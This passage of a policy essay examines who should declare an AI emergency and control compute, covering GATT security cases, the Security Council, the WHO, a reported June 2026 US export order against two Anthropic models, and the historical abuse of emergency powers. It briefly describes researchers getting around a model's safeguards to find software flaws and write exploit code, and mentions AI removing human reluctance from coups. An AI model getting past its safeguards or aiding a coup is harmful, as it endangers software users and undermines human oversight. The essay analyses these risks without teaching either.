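The formula also compares full control only with doing nothing, although there are usually other choices. A lighter system could register and inspect large data centres but leave people free to train what they like unless an inspector finds a specific danger. If it removed 10 percent of the danger, had a 0.05 percent chance of grave misuse and cost 0.02, its benefit would be 0.2 and its total cost 0.05. That is a net benefit of 0.15, compared with 0.1 for full control. Moving from the lighter system to full control would add 0.3 to the benefit and 0.35 to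 the cost. A defender of full control therefore has to show that the extra power is worth its extra danger, not just that AI is dangerous.

The sums also don't show how gains and losses are distributed. If control prevents extinction, everybody benefits, including Nigerians. But the certain loss falls mostly on people who can't get the compute they want, even if the alarm was false. The supplier states would probably lose less, and their companies might profit. A slightly positive total could therefore include a large loss for countries that had no part in the decision.

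The formula leaves out the wrong of acting without their consent. One could add it as another harm, and in the first example any value above 0.1 would reverse the verdict. But many people would say this misunderstands the wrong. A patient who refuses an operation has a complaint against the surgeon who performs it anyway, even if the surgeon was right about the odds. Barbados, which hosts no dangerous project, could complain in the same way. A favourable result would give Barbados a reason to agree to the controls without giving the United States a right to impose them.

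## Who decides that an emergency exists

Arguments from necessity, supreme emergency and precaution each permit an action only if the danger is real, so someone has to decide whether it is. A declaration of emergency is a formal finding that an emergency exists, and it brings emergency powers into effect.

The German jurist Carl Schmitt thought that whoever decides that an emergency exists holds the highest power in a state. "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception", he wrote at the start of *Political Theology* (1922). He used "the exception" to mean a danger so extreme that the law has not provided for it. He argued that lawmakers cannot list such dangers in advance or spell out how to respond, so they can at most name the person who will act. Schmitt concluded that this person decides both whether there is an emergency and how to end it.

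Schmitt joined the Nazi Party in 1933, which is a reason to be careful with his conclusions, but he was right about the limits of rules. Few people drafting a law in 2015 would have thought to mention an AI agent that breaks into a government's data portal. If he was also right about sovereignty, a supplier state that decides for the whole world when a compute emergency exists is claiming to be sovereign over everyone. That claim goes far beyond the permission that the emergency argument can establish.

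Someone can declare an emergency without getting the powers that go with it. In the Roman Republic, the Senate would advise a consul that the city needed a dictator, and the consul would name someone else to the post for up to six months. John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino discuss this arrangement in "The Law of the Exception" (2004). Many constitutional writers hold that the body declaring an emergency should not be the one that gains power from it. Even if that body is honest, people have reason to want a second judgment from someone who doesn't stand to gain.

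Letting only people who gain nothing from an emergency decide whether one exists mainly guards against false alarms. But these people may be slow to notice a real emergency, or have too little access to the evidence to recognise it. Existing institutions balance these two risks in very different ways.

### The state itself, or a court

A power is self-judging if its holder alone decides whether the conditions for using it are met. American officials regard the security exception in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, as self-judging. Article XXI lets a government take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests if the action concerns nuclear materials, concerns arms or other military supplies, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

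In 1949, Czechoslovakia complained about American export controls in an early dispute over Article XXI, the security exception in the GATT trade agreement. The other members sided with the United States, and one delegate argued that each country has to be the final judge of its own security. Under that principle, a country can claim a security need even for ordinary goods, as Sweden did in 1975 when it limited shoe imports on the ground that it might need its own shoemakers in a crisis.

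No panel of the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled on the article until *Russia – Traffic in Transit* in 2019. Ukraine had complained that Russia was restricting freight crossing its territory on the way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia replied that the panel had no power to hear the case, and the United States agreed. The panel decided that the words "which it considers" let a government judge what is necessary, but that a panel can check whether there is a war or other emergency, because that is a question of fact. It found that the conflict between the two countries since 2014 was an emergency, and Russia won.

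The panel also held that a government must state its security interests in good faith, and that its measures must be at least plausible as a way to protect them. The less the situation looks like armed conflict, the more the government has to explain. This comes close to the constitutional rule, because an outsider decides whether the emergency exists and the state then chooses how to respond.

The United States lost on the same point in December 2022. The first Trump administration had put tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium in 2018, citing national security, and China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey had complained to the WTO. American lawyers pointed to a worldwide glut of metal, but the panel ruled that an emergency must be at least comparable to war in its effect on international relations, and that a glut of steel was not. The Biden administration rejected the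 ruling, saying the United States had held for over 70 years that the WTO can't review questions of national security. It then appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members because the United States had been blocking appointments for years, and this left the ruling's status unresolved.

China challenged American chip controls that same month in WTO case DS615. It asked for consultations, the first step in a WTO dispute, and no panel has ruled. If one did, American lawyers would have trouble describing a forecast AI catastrophe as an emergency in international relations, since it has not yet affected those relations. But they might not need to, because the part of Article XXI about military supplies doesn't require an emergency, and advanced chips have obvious military uses.

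A court is also too slow to declare an emergency. The metal tariffs had been in force for almost five years when the panel ruled. But a court can review a declaration afterwards, and even a late ruling has some value, because officials who expect a judge to review their decision have to prepare reasons for it.

### The Security Council

Under Article 39 of the United Nations Charter, the Security Council determines whether there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression". It can then impose sanctions or authorise force. This is the only answer that gives the decider real authority, and affected states accepted that authority when they joined the UN and agreed to carry out the Council's decisions.

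The UN Charter doesn't define a "threat to the peace", and the Security Council has read the phrase broadly. In 2004 it ordered every state to pass laws to stop terrorists and other private groups from getting nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In 2014 it called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. A dangerous AI training run could easily fit this broad reading. The Council can also act quickly. In 1990 it condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on the day it happened.

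A decision by the UN Security Council needs nine of the fifteen votes and no vote against it from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. The United States and China, which have the leading AI companies, can therefore each block a finding about its own companies. Russia similarly vetoed a resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the day after the invasion began. The Council also breaks the constitutional rule that the body declaring an emergency should not be the one that acquires the powers. Rivalry among its members makes both abuse and action less likely.

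### The World Health Organization

In public health, the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern" under the International Health Regulations. The Director-General must first consult a committee of outside experts but doesn't have to follow its advice. The committee should include an expert nominated by the country where the outbreak arose. In July 2022 nine committee members opposed declaring an emergency over mpox and six supported it, but the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one.

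A single official can also be late in declaring an emergency. The WHO's director-general declared one over Ebola in August 2014, more than four months after Guinea reported the outbreak.

A declaration gives the Director-General very little power. He can issue recommendations, but no government has to follow them. He therefore has little to gain from a false alarm, and the damage from one is limited, though countries can lose trade and tourism. A declaration that let somebody switch off data centres would be more tempting to make and much more harmful if mistaken. So the WHO's arrangement would suit an official who only warns the world about an AI danger much better than one with power over compute. Either official would need governments to take part, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO.

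### The American order of June 2026

In June 2026 the American government decided on its own that two AI models were too dangerous for foreigners to use. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to a model rather than the chips used to train it. It is still the best recent example of a supplier state declaring an AI emergency on everybody's behalf.

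Anthropic had released the models, two versions of the same system, on Tuesday 9 June. Claude Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, went to a small number of trusted organisations. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, with safeguards to block that kind of use. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable and had approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Reuters, 2026).

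On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives each side's account of the next day, and both may be true. An official said the government spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details.

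Late that afternoon Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter at Trump's direction. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. This covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called Lutnick that night once he realised what the letter would mean, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

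In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the government acted reluctantly, after Amodei refused its request to fix the problem or withdraw Fable. Nolan writes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) that officials reportedly suspected a Chinese-linked group of already using Amazon's method, but that nobody knew what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with the company.

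The public evidence was thin. Anthropic complained that same night, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. Its later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), describes Amazon's report in more detail. The researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same code.

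Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and had read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. More than 80 security executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions. A US official said that the government had run its own tests, and that two federal agencies, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had found Anthropic's first round of fixes inadequate. According to Anthropic, the Center's researchers eventually agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

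The important measure is how much Fable added to what an attacker could already do and, judging by the public record, it added very little. The government may have had better evidence that it kept secret, but it could have shown that evidence to someone outside the administration, and there is no sign that it did.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule that lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department had often sent such letters about chip exports to China, but never one this broad. The law firm Mayer Brown points out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the department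 had advised companies three times that using software remotely is not an export. It adds that the rule about military intelligence names particular countries, whereas the order covered every foreigner. Rozenshtein, in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), was more sympathetic, calling the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (Members of Congress, 2026), they asked for most of what a court would want to know, including the technical evidence, whether other models could do the same things, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade the department to lift the order. Six days after the order took effect, they also had to ask who in the administration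 would decide.

Legion LegalTech, a Californian company whose software developers include Canadians working from Canada, sued on 23 June, asking a judge to cancel the order, which it called an existential threat to its business (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). Lutnick let some approved organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to the public the next day. Legion then dropped the case, according to its lawyers at Spencer Fane (*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). No judge ruled on whether the order was lawful, so the government remains free to issue a similar one.

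The administration came out of the episode with more power. In his letter lifting the controls, quoted by 9to5Mac, Lutnick noted that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for future releases and to report malicious activity. One official told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would now have to go through the administration. This doesn't prove that officials wanted the power, and some of the new cooperation is probably sensible. But it is what the constitutional rule would lead us to expect when the body that declares an emergency also benefits from it.

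The administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. In August a federal judge found that the Pentagon had acted illegally and had wanted to make a public example of the company (Huamani, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). A divided appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon in a related case (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Sacks denied that the June order was connected to this dispute. He may be right, but his denial would have been easier to believe if an outside body had made the decision.

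Other countries had no say. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals in the United Kingdom had been using Fable. The order also cut off the UK AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch and was still evaluating the models. Few bodies in the world were better placed to give Washington a second opinion.

In November the American government again decided alone, this time about compute. A new Commerce Department rule restricts data centres that give Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips. It also requires licences for sending such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. The rule took effect on the day the department published it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The department cited the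 risk of chips reaching unauthorised users, a more ordinary reason than an emergency, but Malaysia had no more say in the rule than Britain had in the June decision.

### How many states should have to agree?

Even honest governments with no grudges would raise false alarms, and there will be more false alarms if more governments can act alone. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in "The Unilateralist's Curse" (2016). Suppose several people can each take a step that affects all of them, and each will take it if it seems to do more good than harm. Their estimates will differ, so the step happens as soon as one person is optimistic enough, even if everyone else thinks it is a mistake. In one of the paper's examples, a sports team plans a surprise party for its coach, and a single player can spoil it by deciding that it would be more fun to tell him. The paper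 proposes a principle of conformity, under which people give weight to the others' judgment before they act.

In a hypothetical case, five supplier states watch for AI emergencies, and each judges independently. A real emergency occurs in one year out of a hundred. In a year with an emergency, each state has an 80 percent chance of noticing it. In a year without one, each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly thinking there is one.

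If any one state may declare, the chance of a false alarm in a quiet year is 1 − 0.95^5, or 22.6 percent. The chance that all five miss a real emergency is 0.2^5, or about 0.03 percent. The same kind of calculation gives the figures for stricter rules:

| States that must agree | False alarms | Missed emergencies | Share of declarations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 0.03% | 4% |
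| 2 | 2.3% | 0.7% | 31% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 5.8% | 89% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 26% | over 99% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 67% | over 99% |

Choosing between the rules requires comparing the cost of a false alarm, F, with the cost of a miss, M. With one real emergency in a hundred years, the expected cost per year is:

- any one state may declare: 0.99 × 0.2262 × F + 0.01 × 0.00032 × M
- three must agree: 0.99 × 0.00116 × F + 0.01 × 0.0579 × M

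Letting any one state declare an emergency does less expected harm than requiring three states to agree only if missing a real emergency is more than about 387 times as harmful as a false alarm.

Extinction does seem far more than 387 times as bad as a needless pause in one training run, as a defender of the emergency argument will say. But if the declaration gives someone lasting control over the world's compute, a false alarm could be a disaster too, and letting one state declare an emergency would produce a false alarm more often than once every five years. The harm from missing a real emergency is also only the harm that a declaration would have prevented. If control removes just a quarter of the danger, the catastrophe has to be about 1,550 times as bad as the false alarm before one state's word should be enough.

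Requiring two states to agree that an emergency exists does less harm overall than letting one state decide or requiring three to agree, provided that missing a real emergency is between about 41 and 3,150 times as bad as a false alarm. Having a second state confirm the first's judgment removes nine-tenths of the false alarms and still catches more than 99 percent of the real emergencies.

This assumes that the states judge independently, but allies who share intelligence don't. If one agency passes a bad report to four friendly governments, all five may agree because of that single report, as happened to some extent with Iraq's supposed weapons in 2003. Suppose that a shared report misleads all five states in 4 percent of years without an emergency, and that their separate mistakes are rarer, so that each still has a 5 percent chance of error overall. The chance that at least three wrongly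 agree then rises from 0.12 percent to about 4 percent. Similarly, at least five other companies called the White House about Fable after Amazon did, and if they were passing on Amazon's findings, their calls added no independent evidence.

A coalition of close allies is therefore a poor check on its leader, even if it has many members. A sceptical state with its own evidence is a much stronger check, and adding one may mean including states the leader would prefer to leave out.

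A state that might refuse to declare an emergency because the dangerous company is its own should have a vote but not a veto. If all five states must agree, they miss two-thirds of real emergencies even when they all vote honestly, and they miss every one if a single state always refuses. If only three of the five must agree, one state that always refuses raises the share of missed emergencies from 5.8 percent to about 18 percent, but the other four can still declare an emergency.

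### Proposed bodies for AI emergencies

The June order prompted several proposals for a better system. Rasser, in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), wants Congress to create an agency that reviews the security of advanced models, with its own emergency powers and safeguards against capture by industry or politicians. Critics might say that any such agency would be captured. Rasser persuasively replies that the existing system already lets one company's untested claims determine what happens to another company's product. But an American agency would still make the decisions, and his plan for allies to recognise one another's reviews would leave out China and most affected states.

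Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating how serious a weakness in a model's safeguards is. It would measure how much the weakness adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first measure. An agreed scale would leave less room for the discretion that Schmitt thought unavoidable. But companies that sell the models shouldn't make the final decision on the scale or the scores.

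*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese national emergency plan from February 2025 that lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. A Chinese standards committee has since sorted incidents involving generative AI into four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to go further and require developers to commit in advance to specific safety measures if tests show that a model has crossed a danger threshold. A threshold known in advance would be harder to move to punish a rival, though it would help less with dangers nobody had foreseen.

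Most of these plans cover one country's companies. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written jointly by Chinese and foreign experts, proposes a framework centred on the United Nations and criticises export controls as a zero-sum pursuit of advantage. A UN body would give affected states a voice, but if it needed the Security Council's approval before anyone could act, any permanent member could block action.

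A better arrangement might have the supplier states carry out emergency decisions without making them. Technical institutes in several countries, including some affected states, could each test the most capable models and announce their findings. Any one institute could call an urgent meeting, since an unnecessary meeting does little harm. Two might be enough to justify asking for a short pause in a particular training run. Cutting off anyone's access to compute could require a larger majority, with no vetoes.

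The institutes would need their own access to the models, because otherwise they would all depend on what the developer or its government chose to tell them. American and Chinese companies would have to give foreign testers access, and their governments would have to preserve that access during a crisis, when they would be most tempted to cut it off.

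## How emergency powers have been used inside states

A body that can cut off computing power in an emergency is safe only if it uses that power solely against the emergency and then stops, as the emergency argument assumes it will. Nobody has yet held such a power over the world's compute, but governments have held emergency powers over their own citizens for more than two thousand years. Their record is the best available evidence on whether such powers are used only for their intended purpose.

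### From Rome to Seoul

A Roman dictator was appointed for a specific task, usually a war but sometimes just holding an election, and could serve for up to six months. According to tradition, Cincinnatus left his farm in 458 BC, rescued a trapped army and resigned after about two weeks. Historians wrote down most of these early stories centuries later, but the six-month limit seems to have held until the Romans stopped appointing dictators after 202 BC. Sulla revived the office in 82 BC, after capturing Rome with his own army. He took the dictatorship with no time limit, published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward, and eventually resigned. Julius Caesar became dictator for ten years in 46 BC and for life in 44 BC.

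Early Roman dictators had good reason to give up power on time. Their soldiers were citizens who expected to go home, and other senators were waiting for their own turn in high office. By Sulla's day, soldiers relied on their general for land and money, so nobody in Rome could force Sulla to step down.

Germany's 1919 constitution relied on parliament to check emergency powers. Article 48 let the president take emergency measures, including suspending seven basic rights, to restore public safety, but the Reichstag could cancel any measure by majority vote. Friedrich Ebert, the first president, used the article against armed uprisings and then to issue economic decrees. In July 1930 the Reichstag cancelled a budget that President Hindenburg had enacted by decree. Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag and issued the budget again. In 1932 the Reichstag passed five laws, while the president issued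 more than 60 emergency decrees.

On 28 February 1933, the day after a fire destroyed much of the Reichstag building, President Hindenburg signed a decree under Article 48 for Hitler's government. It suspended freedom of speech, freedom of assembly and protection against arbitrary arrest, and stayed in force until 1945. Earlier leaders who were not Nazis had already extended the use of Article 48 from putting down uprisings to passing budgets. The Reichstag couldn't stop this because the president could dissolve it.

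The purpose can change much faster than that. *Wars, Pandemics and Emergencies* (Ng and Gray, 2021) describes how Australia passed a War Precautions Act in 1914, largely to catch residents loyal to Germany, though there were few of them. By July 1915 the regulations banned even true statements that might discourage recruits, and Billy Hughes, who became prime minister that October, used the powers against radicals who opposed the war. The High Court also upheld the government's use of its wartime powers to fix the price of bread.

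In India the emergency served the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, from the start. In June 1975 a court found her guilty of breaking election rules and annulled her election to parliament. Thirteen days later the president, at her request, declared an emergency over "internal disturbance". The police arrested more than 100,000 people, many of whom never had a trial. Parliament, where her party had a huge majority, approved the emergency and amended the constitution to stop the courts from reviewing her election. The Supreme Court ruled that detainees could not challenge their detention. The government also ran a mass sterilisation campaign unrelated to any disturbance, in which doctors sterilised some eight million people in a year, many of them under pressure.

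Indira Gandhi called an election in 1977, apparently expecting to win, and lost. Her successors changed the constitution so that only war, foreign attack or armed rebellion could justify a national emergency. No government has declared one since. But according to the Israel Democracy Institute, Narendra Modi's government has got around these limits by using emergency powers in opposition-governed states and issuing so many presidential orders that they amount to undeclared rule by decree.

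South Korea is the case in which a legal check on emergency powers worked. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, and the army banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's. Under the constitution, a president must lift martial law if a majority of all the Assembly's members demand it. Of the 300 members, 190 got into the building, some by climbing the fence, while their staff blocked soldiers with furniture. At about 1 a.m. all 190 voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn. The Constitutional Court removed him from office four months later.

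South Korea's rule resembles the Weimar one, except that a South Korean president cannot dissolve the Assembly. The rule would not have been enough by itself. Members had time to vote because many of the soldiers were slow to use force against politicians and civilians. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear that AI could remove this kind of human reluctance from a coup. Using a power over compute would require even fewer willing people, since a few officials and engineers might be able to switch off a data centre abroad.

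### The emergency over an expired law

American export controls, which now restrict who may buy advanced chips, were enforced under emergency law for many years. The Export Administration Act of 1979 lapsed in August 2001, on an expiry date set by Congress. President George W. Bush then declared a national emergency in Executive Order 13222, citing the threat from foreigners' unrestricted access to American goods and technology now that the act had expired.

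Bush used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 to keep the old export rules in force. That law lets a president block or regulate many dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad. Bush had a reasonable case for a stopgap, because without any controls a company could have shipped sensitive military technology to almost anyone. But Congress could have ended the emergency at any time by passing a law.

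The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists five earlier emergency orders that presidents issued for the same purpose, the first in October 1983. Based on its dates, such orders were in force for about 28 of the 35 years between then and August 2018.

On 13 August 2018, Trump signed the Export Control Reform Act, which has no expiry date. According to an order from BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, the new act repealed all but three sections of the old one and kept the existing rules in force. Yet a notice published the same day renewed the emergency, still on the grounds that Congress had not renewed the old law (Visual Compliance, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations*, 2018).

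That reason no longer made sense, and later notices replaced it. In the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations* (2025), Trump explained that the old statute's three surviving sections, which deal with sanctions, still depend on emergency powers. He renewed the emergency again in August 2026, in a notice that the U.S. House of Representatives published. The emergency is now more than 25 years old, and Congress could probably make it unnecessary by moving those sections into a new statute.

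This is a much milder failure than Weimar or India. The controls did roughly what Congress intended, and nobody used them to cancel an election. They are still evidence against the idea that an emergency lasts only as long as its danger. This emergency was declared because a law had lapsed, and it continued after a new law replaced the old one. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman would require a larger majority for each renewal, but the president renews this emergency alone.

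The 2018 act also lets the United States control chips without declaring an emergency. Lutnick relied on it when he cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models in June 2026. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) gives an example of how informal these controls can be. In May 2025 BIS announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system for rationing advanced chips, but it only stopped enforcing the rule and never formally removed it. Foreign buyers therefore depend on officials continuing not to enforce it.

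Newer emergencies are more closely related to AI. One from 2023 concerns rivals' progress in sensitive technologies and lets the government restrict American investment in them. Trump extended it in August 2026, according to the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to the Advancement by Countries* (2026). Another, from 2019, concerns foreign-made communications technology. Trump warned of "potentially catastrophic effects" in his notice extending it in May, also in the Federal Register. The language of catastrophe therefore already appears in the emergency notices that American presidents routinely issue every year.

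Existing statutes already give officials plenty of power over AI. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) count the 1977 act among the more promising laws for tracking and licensing AI hardware, training and distribution. They also mention a 1934 communications law that lets a president shut down electronic devices, possibly including servers, in a national emergency, though they think it is unlikely to be used this way. They conclude, correctly, that a full licensing system would need new legislation, but a government in a hurry may settle for a partial one.

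### The tariff ruling

In 2025 Trump became the first president to use the 1977 act to impose tariffs. He declared emergencies over illegal drugs and the trade deficit, then put tariffs on imports from every trading partner. Within about ten weeks the total rate on most Chinese goods rose from 10 percent to 145 percent.

On 20 February 2026, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise tariffs. The act lets the president "regulate" imports, but a tariff is a tax, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. In a part of the opinion that only two other justices joined, Chief Justice John Roberts quoted a 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". He noted that dozens of emergencies under the act were still in effect, including the first, which President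 Carter declared in 1979 over the Iranian hostage crisis. He added that Congress can end an emergency over a president's objection only with enough votes to override a veto.

The Court decided what the president may do in an emergency, but not whether one existed. Trump ended the tariffs that day but left the emergencies in effect. In March, as the Brennan Center's list shows, he extended the trade deficit emergency for another year.

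The ruling changes very little for chips. The 1977 act expressly lets a president "prevent or prohibit" exports, and the Court declined to set the outer limits of the powers the act grants. So a president who cannot use the act to put a 10 percent tariff on Malaysian goods may still be able to use it to stop all sales of advanced chips to Malaysia, which could hurt Malaysia far more.

The Regulatory Review's *Trade Regulation by Emergency* (2026) calls the holding narrow but significant, because domestic law has to do more to restrain governments acting alone now that international trade law no longer can. That is true, but the plaintiffs were seven American small businesses and twelve U.S. states. If an emergency measure hurts Americans, their lawsuit may also help foreigners, but a chip ban that hurts only foreigners might never get to court.

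### What the statistics can show

Famous cases can mislead because few people remember the emergencies that ended on time, but statistical studies include those too. *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) reports that at least 137 countries declared one or more states of emergency between 1985 and 2014.

The same two economists studied natural disasters in *Emergencies* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2022). About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions, and the economists compared countries by how much these provisions favour the executive. Parts of their index of emergency powers, which they also use in *This time is different?*, measure how hard the constitution makes it to declare an emergency and what the government gains by declaring one. For disasters of similar severity, more people died where the constitution gave the executive more advantages,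 although the economists had expected stronger powers to help governments cope. Basic rights also suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare.

Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext for gaining power. They may be right, but other explanations also fit. For example, a country with a weak civil service might both give its president sweeping powers and have houses that collapse in earthquakes. The result is stronger evidence against the claim that more power saves lives than for any one explanation of why it doesn't.

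In *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), Lührmann and Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracies were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Their first version put the figure at 59 percent. In Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), they explain that they combined records of declared emergencies with the judgments of more than 3,000 country experts, who had identified 54 serious declines. They also allowed for other influences, such as economic development and inequality. Most emergencies don't end democracy, and the 75 percent is a relative increase. If a democracy had a 2 percent chance of starting to decline in an ordinary year, it would have a 3.5 percent chance under a state of emergency.

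The bigger difficulty is selection. A leader who already means to weaken democracy has more reason to declare an emergency, so emergencies and decline would go together even if emergencies did no harm. Imagine 100 democracies, of which 80 are healthy and have a 1 percent chance of declining this year, while 20 have leaders who are already undermining them and a 10 percent chance. Suppose that 8 of the healthy ones and 5 of the others declare emergencies, and that this has no effect on anything. The average chance of decline is then

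- under an emergency: (8 × 1 + 5 × 10) / 13 = 4.46 percent
- without one: (72 × 1 + 15 × 10) / 87 = 2.55 percent

The first figure is 75 percent higher than the second, and that difference is the entire published effect. Controlling for wealth and inequality helps only a little, because neither indicates what a leader intends. Lührmann and Rooney recognized this problem, and in the 2019 version, *When Democracy has a Fever*, they compared emergencies to a fever, which may be a symptom of a serious illness and also make it worse.

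During the pandemic, governments that were already weakening democracy were more likely to give formal notice that they were suspending human rights obligations, according to *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024). The notices tended to soften the effects, so a declared emergency may be safer than an undeclared one.

Natural disasters partly avoid the problem, because they happen regardless of a leader's intentions. Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions* studied established democracies between 1973 and 2018, comparing emergencies declared over natural disasters with those declared over domestic events that people had caused, such as unrest. Democracy declined after the human-caused emergencies but not after the natural disasters. This suggests that the reason for declaring an emergency matters more than the declaration.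 Peltz also found less abuse where the high court was independent and the opposition could investigate the government.

People would cause an AI emergency, and a government would have considerable freedom in deciding when to declare one, so it probably belongs with the more dangerous kind of emergency. Affected states also lack the protections Peltz identified. They have no high court with authority over the supplier states and no opposition party to represent them in Washington.

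Whether a government acted legally is a poor guide to whether it abused emergency powers. Hindenburg's budget decrees and Gandhi's emergency both followed legal forms. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) identified 115 of 853 declarations as unlawful, about 13 percent. It also found that declarations were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them, perhaps because governments sometimes ignore the requirement instead of meeting it.

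### Is the danger overstated?

Luke Kemp, a researcher who studies how societies collapse, thinks politicians generally tend to reach for more power in a crisis. He calls this the "stomp reflex", as summarised in CSER's *The 'Stomp Reflex'* (2021), and worries that exceptional rules then become normal. The American export emergency fits this pattern well, and so does Weimar before 1933. South Korea fits only the first part, because Yoon reached for more power but lost the presidency.

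The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think such fears are exaggerated. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they argue that nobody has convincingly explained how each emergency would leave government permanently stronger. American governments restricted liberty in the Civil War and both world wars, and liberty recovered each time. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they add that elections and public opinion restrain a modern president much more than statutes do, and that rich democracies rarely become dictatorships.

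The sceptics have a point that emergency powers need not make a democracy collapse. The United States has had dozens of emergencies in force at once and still holds elections. Another sceptical essay, *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, tentatively concludes that terrorism damages democracy less through emergency powers than through populist politics and the growth of a repressive state apparatus. This conclusion is less reassuring for control of computing power, because a licensing system would need inspectors, registries and remote switches, all of which could outlast the emergency.

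The political restraint that Posner and Vermeule trust is also weakest when a government uses emergency powers against foreigners, who cannot vote it out. Indira Gandhi had to face the people her government had jailed and sterilised, and they voted her out. An American president who cuts off Malaysia's supply of chips will never face Malaysian voters, and American voters may not notice or may approve.

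Emergency powers are harder to check when a government acts quickly and in secret. Ng and Gray cite Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg's argument that a pandemic constrains a government more than a security crisis does, because a pandemic moves fairly slowly, many people hold the relevant information, and the national government needs local ones to carry out its plans. An AI emergency would probably be more like a security crisis, as the hurried and secretive order against Anthropic's models suggests.

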